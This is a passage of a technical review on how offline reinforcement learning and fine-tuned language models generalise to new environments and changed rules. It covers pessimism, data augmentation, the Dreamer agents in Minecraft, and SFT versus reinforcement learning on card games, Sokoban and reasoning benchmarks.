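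Even pessimism ten times as large as the best return did no harm, which supports the theorem despite the problem in its proof. More pessimism helped, because the researchers lowered the value of every action except the best one, which widened the gap in value between it and the others. A real offline learner doesn't know the best action in advance and may lower that action's value too.

The margin also complicates the comparison between the two kinds of pessimism. The uneven version lowered most wrong actions by only 0.01 and varied just two of the nine actions. Its result of 0.68 at η = 1 is therefore better compared with the 0.76 that even pessimism reached at η = 0.01 than with the 0.99. By that comparison, unevenness lowered the result by about 0.08, and the margin probably accounts for the rest of the difference. At η = 10, the network no longer performed well even in the training positions,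 so a failure to generalise does not fully explain its low return in new ones.

### Two ways to use rotated copies

If someone knows the symmetry of a task, they can teach it to the agent by data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data. Weltevrede and colleagues recorded ten episodes at a single shoulder position and trained IQL and CQL on them. They made the copies by rotating the observations by multiples of 90 degrees, and compared two main ways of using them.

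The usual way is to add the copies to the dataset and train as before. The other is to train on the original data and add a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different outputs for an observation o and its rotated copy:

$$L = L_{\text{offline}} + c\,\big\lVert f(o) - f(\mathrm{rotate}(o)) \big\rVert^2$$

Here f(o) is the network's output and c sets the strength of the penalty. With IQL, the researchers applied both methods to the policy. CQL has no separate policy in these experiments, so they applied both to its action values. The table shows returns at new positions. The "noisy" recordings come from an expert that moved at random 60% of the time, and the mixed ones are half expert and half noisy.

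| Method and data | No copies | Copies added to the data | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, noisy | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, noisy | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Without the copies, CQL achieved the full return at the recorded position with all three datasets, and IQL with two of them. At other positions, neither achieved much more than half the full return. Both ways of using the copies helped a great deal.

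The consistency loss did much better than the bigger dataset only for IQL with mixed or noisy data. Weltevrede and colleagues explain that the loss makes the agent act the same way in equivalent states, whether or not the action is right, and their theorems suggest that this matters more than accurate values. When the researchers reused the weights from the original observations, the results hardly changed. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that IQL misestimates the values of the rotated copies and so gives the wrong weight to the actions it clones.

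The effect also depended on which networks the loss was applied to. When it was applied only to IQL's value networks, returns at new positions stayed close to those without any copies. IQL's policy is a separate network, and it was still trained only on the original position.

### Recordings without labels

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also dispute that pessimism must hurt in new environments. They prove that an offline learner can find a nearly optimal policy for new environments if it makes a separate pessimistic estimate for each training environment and then looks for the policy with the best average estimate. The policy's error shrinks with more training environments and with data that better cover what the best policy does in each one.

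They blame the failures partly on pooling the recordings without noting which environment each came from. In their example, two environments look identical and offer three actions. Each outer action is recorded only in the environment where it earns 1, and the middle action only where it earns 0. A learner that relies on the pooled data therefore chooses an outer action, even though the outer actions average 0 across both environments and the middle one averages 0.5.

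Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why cloning beat offline reinforcement learning on Procgen. But the example doesn't show an advantage for cloning, because a clone of the pooled recordings would also choose an outer action almost every time. Procgen levels also usually look different, so an agent has some information about which level it is in.

### Values, policies and unfamiliar states

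Offline reinforcement learning can also fail for reasons unrelated to pessimism. Many methods first estimate values and then use them to train a policy. The second step is called policy extraction. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) asked whether performance suffers most from poor value estimates, poor policy extraction, or poor choices in states that the policy encounters only during testing.

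The experiment combined three ways of learning values with three ways of extracting a policy, and varied the amount of data for each step separately. It took 15,488 training runs in eight environments, including mazes, walking robots and robot arms. The extraction method often mattered more than the way the values were learned. An alternative to IQL's weighted cloning trains the policy to choose high-value actions directly, with a penalty for straying from the recorded ones. It did as well as weighted cloning or better in 15 of 16 comparisons. On one walking task, with IQL's method of learning values used for both, it scored 191 and weighted cloning scored 99.

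Weighted cloning can't go beyond the range of the recorded actions, and a few examples can dominate it because the weights are exponential. An example with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². This may have contributed to IQL's poor results on Procgen. The alternative relies on small adjustments to continuous actions such as forces, so it would need changes to work with a game's separate buttons.

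To study unfamiliar states, Park and colleagues measured how far a policy's actions were from those of a strong expert:

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[(\pi(s) - \pi^*(s))^2\right]$$

They measured this error on the training states, on held-out states from the same dataset, and on the states the policy itself reached. They then let agents trained offline with IQL continue learning online in six tasks. In many of them, performance improved while the errors on the training and held-out states stayed flat. Only the error on the policy's own states fell, and it was the best predictor of performance. The error on held-out states was therefore a poor guide to how well an agent would act, even in the same environment.

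Park and colleagues found two remedies. One is to record more varied data. Adding noise to an expert's actions made the recordings worse as demonstrations but generally improved the agents trained on them. The other is to correct the policy during the test, for example by shifting each action slightly in the direction that raises its estimated value. This helped in many of the eight tasks they tried, so the value estimates evidently contained information about unfamiliar states that the policy had not learned.

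Some later results fit these findings. Ni and colleagues also got their weakest results with narrow coverage. In the arm experiments, changing IQL's values without changing its policy did not help. But Mao and colleagues still focused on unrecorded actions and left unrecorded states out of their analysis.

### From the arm to less regular tasks

The arm task is unusually regular because its positions differ only by a known rotation. When Weltevrede and colleagues also varied the arm's starting pose in their 2025 experiments, networks trained on four combinations of position and pose had returns of 1.20 in training and 0.39 in the test. Adding recordings from other starting poses at the same shoulder positions raised the test return only to 0.49. Random poses helped as much as poses chosen to match the rotations.

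More varied data also helped in Four Rooms, a grid game with no obvious symmetry of this kind. The original agent earned 0.92 in training and 0.74 on new layouts. Averaging the outputs of ten networks that copied it on more varied data gave significantly better results on the new layouts. Variety therefore seems to help beyond symmetric tasks, but the consistency loss may not, because using it requires knowing which changes leave the right action the same. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be limited to tasks where this is known, and they tested it only on the arm.

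Their theorems show that a pessimistic agent can still cope with new environments, but they don't rule out pessimism as a cause of the Procgen failures. The theorems assume perfect play in the training environments, whereas BCQ, CQL and IQL were well behind even on their training levels. A more direct test would be to vary the strength of CQL's penalty on Procgen and compare agents that do equally well on the training levels. If pessimism causes the failures, the agents with the weaker penalty should do better on new levels.

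## Finding diamonds in Minecraft by acting and from recorded play

In the game Minecraft, the player digs and builds in a world made of blocks. To get a diamond, the player first has to collect or make eleven other items, from a log to an iron pickaxe, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. DreamerV3, the agent that Chen and colleagues used for their tandem experiment, learned to do this by playing, and its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings of people playing. Both get diamonds in fewer than 1% of episodes, and their conditions differed too much for these scores to show which way of learning is better. But a comparison between Dreamer 4 and clones trained on the same recordings shows that an offline agent can do better in new worlds if it practises in imagined ones.

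AI has now gone further in Minecraft than finding diamonds. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes a team of four Gemini 4 agents that finished the whole game.

### Practising in a learned copy of the game

Both Dreamer agents use a world model, like the agents of Güzel and colleagues. When an agent learns from recorded play, its model first learns to predict what follows the recent screens and the player's action, including any reward.

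The policy then trains inside the model. It starts from a recorded moment and chooses an action, and the model predicts the result. The policy chooses its next action from that prediction, and this repeats until the imagined episode ends. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely if they led to better imagined results than expected.

This trains the policy on its own choices while the data stay fixed. In the earlier example, going up earned 10 and going down earned 4, but the passive agent valued going down at 12 and never corrected that estimate. An agent with a world model would try going down in its imagination. If the model has learned from the five recorded moves down that going down earns 4, the policy will go back to choosing up.

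If nobody ever went down in the recordings, the model's prediction for going down is a guess. A guess of 12 would teach the policy to go down, and no new data would correct it. Training also steers the policy towards such errors, because it reinforces whatever earns the most in the model. If digging leads to a diamond in 2% of imagined attempts, but a flaw in the model turns a dropped torch into a diamond in 10%, the policy will learn to drop torches.

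Testing the model on recorded play may not reveal these flaws. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), a world model of a team battle game did well on its recorded games but failed on games that the trained policy played. Practice in long imagined episodes carried over to the real game only after the researchers added real data from situations the policy reached and used real games to select policies. Small errors can also build up, because each prediction starts from the last one. *Embodied Graph* (2026) measures this by running a model for up to 500 steps and comparing the imagined states with the real ones.

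### DreamerV3 learns by playing

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained DreamerV3 in Minecraft without any human recordings. The agent continually plays, stores its experience in a replay buffer, improves its world model and practises in imagined episodes of about 16 steps. A separate network estimates the rewards after those 16 steps. If the policy learns to exploit a flaw in the world model, it will act the same way in the real game, and the failure becomes training data for the world model.

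The agent saw a 64×64-pixel image, its health and a count of every item it carried. It chose among 25 actions, some of which crafted an item in a single step. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break faster, because breaking a block of wood in the normal game requires holding a button down for up to 400 steps. An untrained policy has about a 1 in 10⁵⁶⁰ chance of doing that. The agent earned 1 point the first time it got each of the twelve items in an episode. Episodes ended after 30 minutes or when the player died.

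Ten agents trained for 100 million steps each, about 1,400 hours of play, and all ten found at least one diamond, but they did not find diamonds reliably. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that the agents got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. Since 100 million steps make up at least 2,800 episodes, even a rare success was likely to happen at some point. The average return was 9.1, so a typical episode got as far as about the ninth item. Three other online algorithms averaged between 5.1 and 7.1 and never found a diamond.

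Hafner and colleagues published curves showing the share of episodes in which DreamerV3 reached each stage as training progressed, with no separate set of test episodes. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) lists values read from these curves after about 10 million steps, a tenth of the full training. At that point, DreamerV3 collected a log in 95.0% of episodes and made a crafting table in 91.3%, but made an iron pickaxe in only 1.7% and found no diamonds.

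### Dreamer 4 learns from recordings

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) developed Dreamer 4 using 2,541 hours of play, a tenth of which they kept for evaluation. Paid contractors had recorded the play for VPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The recordings contain the screen, the mouse and keyboard actions, and events such as crafting an item.

The world model first learned to predict the video. The researchers then added a policy that cloned the players' actions and a reward model that learned from the recorded events when a task had succeeded. There were 20 tasks, such as mining a log, and the policy received a label for the current one. Finally, the policy practised in the world model, starting from recorded moments, with this loss:

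$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{A<0}\big[\ln \pi(a \mid s)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{A\ge 0}\big[\ln \pi(a \mid s)\big] + 0.3\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}})\big]$$

Here A is the advantage of an action in the imagined episode. Minimising the loss lowers the probability of actions with a negative advantage and raises the probability of the others. The last term penalises the policy's distance from the original clone. This makes it harder for the policy to exploit errors in parts of the game that the recordings don't cover. The loss also doesn't depend on the size of the advantage, which may limit the effect of a single very wrong prediction.

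The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a random new world. The agents received instructions from a fixed list of tasks, except for the VPT agent, which could not take instructions. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent got each item. The VPT agent is a clone trained on 270,000 hours of web video, for which another network had predicted the players' actions. Gemma 3 is a Google model already trained on images and text.

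| Item | VPT clone | Clone from scratch | Clone built on Gemma 3 | Clone built on the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
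| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond (the goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The clone built on the world model is Dreamer 4 before its imagined practice, so the last two columns differ only in that practice. The practice made no difference to the easy items, but it raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%. Successful episodes also reached the iron pickaxe sooner, after an average of 13.3 minutes instead of 17.0.

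The diamond result is less certain because it rests on seven episodes. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 290 episodes and found a diamond in 7 of them. At the same rate, the clone would have found about four diamonds with its 169 pickaxes. It found none, which could still be bad luck. The difference in iron pickaxes is much stronger evidence that the practice worked.

Much of Dreamer 4's success came from learning to predict video and from task labels. Even before any imagined practice, learning to predict video made the clone far better than one trained from scratch, which made an iron pickaxe in only 0.6% of episodes. Without the task labels, the clone built on the world model made one in 0.1% of episodes. The fixed list of tasks thus supplied a plan that the agent did not have to discover.

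On Procgen, cloning beat the common offline reinforcement learning methods. Dreamer 4 started from a good clone and stayed close to it, so it was less likely to do worse than the clone. It outperformed clones after practising in a world model, as did the agents of Güzel and colleagues.

### Why the two diamond scores don't compare

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of human play |
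| Input | 64×64 image, item counts, health | 360×640 image |
| Controls | 25 actions, one-step crafting, fast block breaking | Mouse and keyboard, normal block breaking |
| Guidance | Reward for each new item | Human examples, task labels and a fixed list of tasks |
| Episode | 30 minutes or until death | 60 minutes, and the player returns after dying |
| Network | 200 million parameters | 2 billion parameters |
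| Diamonds | 0.4% of episodes | 0.7% of episodes |

Some of these differences favour Dreamer 4, such as the longer episodes and the human examples, while the simpler controls, among others, favour DreamerV3. Nobody knows how much each one matters, so the 0.3-point difference doesn't measure the value of acting.

Researchers can remove some of the differences after testing. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* did this for an agent called Mirror by cutting off its 60-minute test episodes at 30 minutes or the first death. Of 128 episodes, 48 ended early because the player died. Under these rules, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of episodes, compared with 1.7% for DreamerV3 after a similar number of steps, and neither found a diamond. The same cut would be easy to apply to Dreamer 4. Its successful episodes took an average of 20.7 minutes to reach a diamond, so most would probably fall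 within the 30-minute limit, but some may have included a death. The controls and inputs would still differ.

VPT used mouse and keyboard in both its offline and online stages, so the two can be compared. Its clone never made a wooden pickaxe in the test above. After 194,000 hours of online reinforcement learning, the VPT agent found diamonds and made diamond pickaxes. Acting in the game clearly helped a great deal, but the online stage took about 76 times as many hours as Dreamer 4's whole dataset contains. Dreamer 4 showed that much of the early progress was possible without online learning.

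### New worlds with the same rules

Every episode takes place in a newly generated world, so an agent has to recognise trees and iron in unfamiliar landscapes and can't rely on memorised locations. But wood always comes from trees, the recipes stay the same and diamonds always lie deep underground, so this is an in-distribution test, like new Procgen levels from the same generator. It doesn't show whether an agent would cope with changed recipes or a different goal.

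DreamerV3 trained in a new world every episode, like the CoinRun agent with unlimited levels, so its training score should be close to its score in new worlds. Dreamer 4's training score comes from imagined episodes, so the gap that matters is between success in the world model and success in the game. Hafner and colleagues had people attempt 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall, and they succeeded in 14. However, the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves, so a policy could learn to rely on such mistakes.

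One experiment went beyond the usual landscapes, though it tested only the world model and not the policy. Minecraft has two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, with different blocks and scenery. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from all three dimensions but gave it the players' actions only for the ordinary world. They then measured how well it predicted the effects of actions in the other two, on a scale where 0% is the score of a model trained without actions and 100% is the score of a model trained with all of them. It scored 76% on one measure of image quality and 80% on another. The model had evidently learned what the actions do, and this carried over to new scenery. It still needed video of that scenery, because in an earlier trial a model trained only on the ordinary world predicted the Nether poorly.

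### Training offline to adapt later

Dreamer 4's policy does not change after training. If the agent searches a cave and finds nothing, it no longer remembers the search ten seconds later. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an agent will go on learning after deployment, offline training should produce a policy that remembers what it has tried, still explores actions the recordings lack and changes course when they fail, rather than a fixed, cautious one. The agent would treat its environment as uncertain, as in the two-doors example, and use its first attempts to find out which environment it is in.

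They worry that caution learned during offline training can be hard to undo. If offline training leaves a useful action in some state with a probability of one in a million, the agent will try it about once in a million visits to that state, so later online training will rarely have a chance to reinforce it.

The main evidence comes from the method without a pessimistic penalty that Ni and colleagues tested on simulated robots. Dropping the penalty brings back the danger of overestimated values, and they found that long imagined episodes can control it. If an imagined episode lasts H steps, the target for its first action is

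$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{j}\, \hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^{H} Q$$

where the r̂ are the rewards the world model predicts and Q is the value estimate for the point where the episode stops. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 10 in Q adds 9.5 to the target after 5 steps but only 1.3 after 200. When Ni and colleagues cut imagined episodes off at a stricter limit on disagreement between the models, one that a tenth of the recorded steps would have exceeded, the method's average on the 12 robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Long episodes only help if the model's predicted rewards are good, so this exchanges one source of error for another.

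Memory helped on some datasets but not others. On the same 12 datasets, an agent that saw only the current state averaged 75.8, against 80.1 for the agent with memory. On nine other robot datasets, the agent without memory did slightly better, 66.8 against 64.7. On four mazes with a simulated ant, it scored 1.3 and the agent with memory scored 43.2. On the full set of six ant mazes, the agent with memory averaged 28.8, far below the 64.9 of the best earlier method that used a world model.

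The method also needed two settings chosen separately for each dataset. Ni and colleagues chose them by testing policies in the real environment, which a purely offline project could not do. Only the example with two slot machines directly shows an agent exploring and then correcting itself, and none of the robot tests changed the environment, so the claim of better adaptation to changed environments still rests mostly on argument rather than experiments.

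One objection is that caution should come first, because value estimates for untried actions are unreliable and a mistake can cause serious harm. Ni's position paper, *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, accepts this for policies that will be deployed without further training, and for fields such as healthcare, where trying an unfamiliar action may be unacceptable. Another objection is that offline training only needs to produce a decent starting policy, which online learning can then improve. The paper agrees when the agent can practice extensively, as VPT could, but not when it gets only a few attempts.

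The disagreement depends partly on what researchers measure. Suppose a cautious policy earns 0.5 in every episode, while an adaptive one earns 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 in its first five. The cautious policy scores higher in a test of one episode, but the adaptive one scores higher in a test of five, by 3.0 to 2.5. Most offline benchmarks, including the Minecraft test, don't let the agent carry experience from one episode to the next. Ni and colleagues propose adding up the return over several episodes in the same environment, and testing both in environments that match the recordings and in ones that have changed.

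## Fine-tuned language models on a card game with changed rules

Most of the agents described so far began as untrained networks. A language model has already learned from a great deal of text, so it can follow many instructions before fine-tuning, which can improve or damage that ability. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning made a model better at following changed rules in a card game and a navigation task, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made it much worse. The paper's title became a popular summary of how the two methods differ, but later experiments show that SFT can also teach a model to follow changed rules if the training examples are varied and include worked reasoning.

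### Recorded answers and the model's own answers

SFT is offline because all its answers exist before training starts. Reinforcement learning is online because the model keeps writing new answers for a program to score, even though the questions usually come from a fixed list. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, write the two aims like this:

$$\text{SFT: } \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*) \sim D}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big] \qquad\quad \text{RL: } \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

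Here x is a question, y\* is the recorded answer, y is an answer from the current model, and r is its reward. SFT lowers the probability of every answer except the recorded one, including other correct ones, while reinforcement learning can reward any correct answer. The methods differ in where the answers come from and in whether they use rewards, and the experiments below change both at once.

### A king worth 13

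In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt always states the current rule.

For example, the model might have to make 24 from an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. The training rule counts the king as 10, so 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24 is a correct answer. The new rule counts the king as 13, so the same formula gives 13 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 33, and the model has to find another, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

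In the navigation task, the model follows written directions along real streets, turning at landmarks such as a named restaurant. In training, it chooses compass directions, such as "northeast". In the test, it chooses turns such as "left" and "slightly right", so it must account for which way it is facing.

Both tasks have text and image versions. Chu and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on each task with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computing power. They also tested the image versions with the same rules but new pictures, using red cards after training on black ones and nine cities around the world after training in New York. The table shows percentages in the changed conditions.

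| Test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new rule | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game with images, new rule | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation in text, new rule | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, new rule | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card game, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

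The starting model could already follow the new navigation rule, but more SFT cut its score from 80.8% to 1.3%.

The gains from reinforcement learning are harder to compare because the measures differ. In the card game, a hand counts as solved if any of up to five attempts is right, and even with reinforcement learning the model failed 85% of hands under the new rule. The navigation figures for the new rule are the share of individual steps that were right. If errors were independent, a model with 80.8% step accuracy would complete about 12% of ten-step routes, and one with 91.8% would complete about 42%. With images, the 45.0% step accuracy is too low to complete many routes, and neither method completed more than 1% of them. The result for new cities comes from a benchmark of only 18 routes, of which 77.8% is 14.

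SFT also did poorly on the image version of the card game under the training rule. Chu and colleagues tried ten more settings, and none raised the success rate clearly above 30%. At least in that version, a failure to generalize does not fully explain the low score under the new rule.

### Where reinforcement learning had to start

When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the card game without any SFT first, every run failed. The original model wrote long, rambling responses from which the scoring program could not extract an answer, so the model had no successes to learn from. Reinforcement learning could preserve and extend a model's ability to follow a new rule, but it failed to restore that ability in a model that had received far too much SFT and whose step accuracy under the new navigation rule was already below 1%.

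How much SFT to do first is still an open question. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SFT can impair later reinforcement learning, but also that SFT followed by reinforcement learning performed best in one comparison after researchers corrected bugs in the training software.

Feedback between attempts also contributed to the gains. During reinforcement learning, a program checked the model's formula, reported whether it was right, and let the model try again. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new card rule by 0.48 percentage points with one attempt per hand, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten.

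The SFT examples, by contrast, contained only perfect first answers. Chu and colleagues tested whether this explained the difference by training on records that included wrong attempts and the checker's messages. Success under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT memorises regardless of its training data. But the records all used the same rule, so the experiment didn't test whether SFT on examples with varied rules would generalise.

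### Instructions that never changed

Lin and colleagues repeated the card-game experiment with two other models, one Qwen and one Llama. They also added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The commands were always up, down, left and right in training, but the test prompts renamed them, for example as A, B, C and D.

SFT again failed under most of the new rules. To find out why, the researchers built "fake environments", in which the prompt stated a new rule but the scoring still followed the old one, so a model could do well only by ignoring the new rule. In Sokoban, the Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles, 0% of puzzles with renamed commands, and 93% of puzzles in the fake environment. In the card game, the Llama model scored 71% under the training rule, 0% when face cards counted as 5, and 68% in the fake version.

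So these models could still play, but by the old rules. Early in training, they mostly gave answers in the form that the new instructions required, but they soon stopped. The instructions had been identical in every example, so SFT never penalised the model for ignoring them. The 10,000 different training hands shared one rule, which makes them more like a single game level than 10,000. In CoinRun, always placing the coin at the far right had a similar effect. The Qwen model was an exception in the card game, solving about a quarter of hands when face cards counted as 5 or 7, and almost none in the fake version.

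This explanation is incomplete, because reinforcement learning in Chu and colleagues' experiment also used a single rule, and the model could still follow others. Part of the reason may be that a model changes less when it learns from its own answers. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning largely preserved a model's internal representations, while SFT quickly added specialised ones. Lin and colleagues tried to get a similar effect by adding a penalty to SFT for moving the weights away from their original values. With a strong penalty, the Llama model's success in Sokoban with numbered commands rose from 0% to 62%, but its success with the usual commands fell from 92% to 77%.

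### Varied rules and worked reasoning

A more direct remedy is to vary the instructions. For Sokoban, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words in every example and defined those words in the prompt. For the card game, they used several rules for face cards, such as counting them all as 8, or counting jacks as 7, queens as 8 and kings as 9.

The researchers also tried adding worked reasoning to teach the model to write out its thinking before the answer. A Qwen3 model already trained on the same task with reinforcement learning wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the researchers discarded the wrong ones. The next table gives the share of card-game hands solved, with the Qwen model first and the Llama model second.

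| Training | Training rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| SFT, varied rules | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.26 / 0.18 |
| SFT, both | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.29 / 0.23 |
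| Reinforcement learning | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.22 / 0.37 |

Training on varied rules helped a lot when face cards were worth 5, but hardly at all under the rule Chu and colleagues used for their test. Under that rule, the model has to notice that a king is now worth 13 and calculate with numbers above 10, which never occurred in training. Varied rules help only with noticing the new value. Worked reasoning helped with both, presumably because a model that calculates step by step can handle an unfamiliar number, while a model that writes the formula immediately has to rely on combinations it has seen.

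In Sokoban, new names for the commands don't make the puzzle any harder, and the results were different. These are the Qwen model's scores:

| Training | Usual commands | Letters | Random symbols | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| SFT, varied commands | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
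| SFT, both | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

In Sokoban, training with varied commands was enough for the model to handle new command names, but training on worked reasoning alone was not. Neither varied commands nor reinforcement learning helped with harder puzzles. In both games, scores under the training rule poorly predicted scores under other rules. For example, the model trained only on answers had one of the highest scores with the usual Sokoban commands and the lowest with new ones.

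SFT with both improvements beat reinforcement learning in every column except the Llama model's five-card hands. However, the reinforcement learning was not especially strong. With it, the Llama model solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles with the usual commands, compared with 99% for the best SFT version. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average over these same tests, which inflates every method's scores. They did not repeat the navigation task, so nobody has shown directly that varied instructions would have prevented the fall to 1.3%, although renaming the Sokoban commands is a similar change.

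### A dip before the gain

Changing a rule is a fairly small change to the training task. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested larger changes by training models only on mathematics and testing them on programming, science and general instructions. The training set contained 20,480 problems, each with long worked reasoning from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that reached the correct answer. They trained the main model, Qwen3-14B, for eight passes through the set, with 80 updates per pass. The scores below are percentages, averaged over three runs.

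| Updates | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

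Performance fell sharply at first, then recovered and passed its starting level in every subject. The model seems to have learned to match the length of the worked examples before it learned to use their reasoning. In one geometry problem, the model after 40 updates repeatedly wrote that its approach had failed, but it never switched to a simpler one and ran out of space before answering. The fully trained model made a mistake on the same problem, found it by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it.

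After one pass through the training data, mathematics scores had risen by almost 13 points and science scores by only four, while instruction-following had got worse. Ren and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies reported poor generalisation because they stopped training too soon. Training can also go on for too long. Scores fell broadly, even in mathematics, after 16 passes with a doubled learning rate that never decreased.

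The quality and form of the examples also mattered. The next table compares four training sets of about the same size after all eight passes. Two of the alternatives use the same mathematics problems, one with the exploratory reasoning removed and the other with short human-written solutions of mixed quality. Countdown is an arithmetic game much like the card game, in which the player combines numbers to reach a target.

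| Training set | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, reasoning removed | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Science scores rose from 44.1% to 63.3% after SFT on mathematics alone. (The paper's appendix lists 41.8% for the untrained model, as in the previous table, so the gain is about 20 points either way.) Even training on the toy game added nine points in science, though the game is unlikely to have taught the model any science. The model probably learned a way of working that carried over, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Training on low-quality solutions made the model worse at all four kinds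 of task, including mathematics.

At the end of training, the five models ranked in the same order in mathematics, programming and science. The order was different for following instructions, where the version without the exploratory reasoning did best. The mathematics score was therefore a good guide to other reasoning tasks once training had finished, but it was misleading after 40 updates, when mathematics was up ten points and science was slightly down.

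The strength of the original model also affected the results. After training on the same long-reasoning data, an 8-billion-parameter model's science score rose from 39.7% to 48.5%, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model's fell from 14.3% to 9.4%. Random guessing would get 25% on these four-option questions, so the smallest model probably scored low mainly because it failed to finish with a usable answer. Its answers still averaged about 28,000 tokens at the end of training, close to the limit of 32,768.

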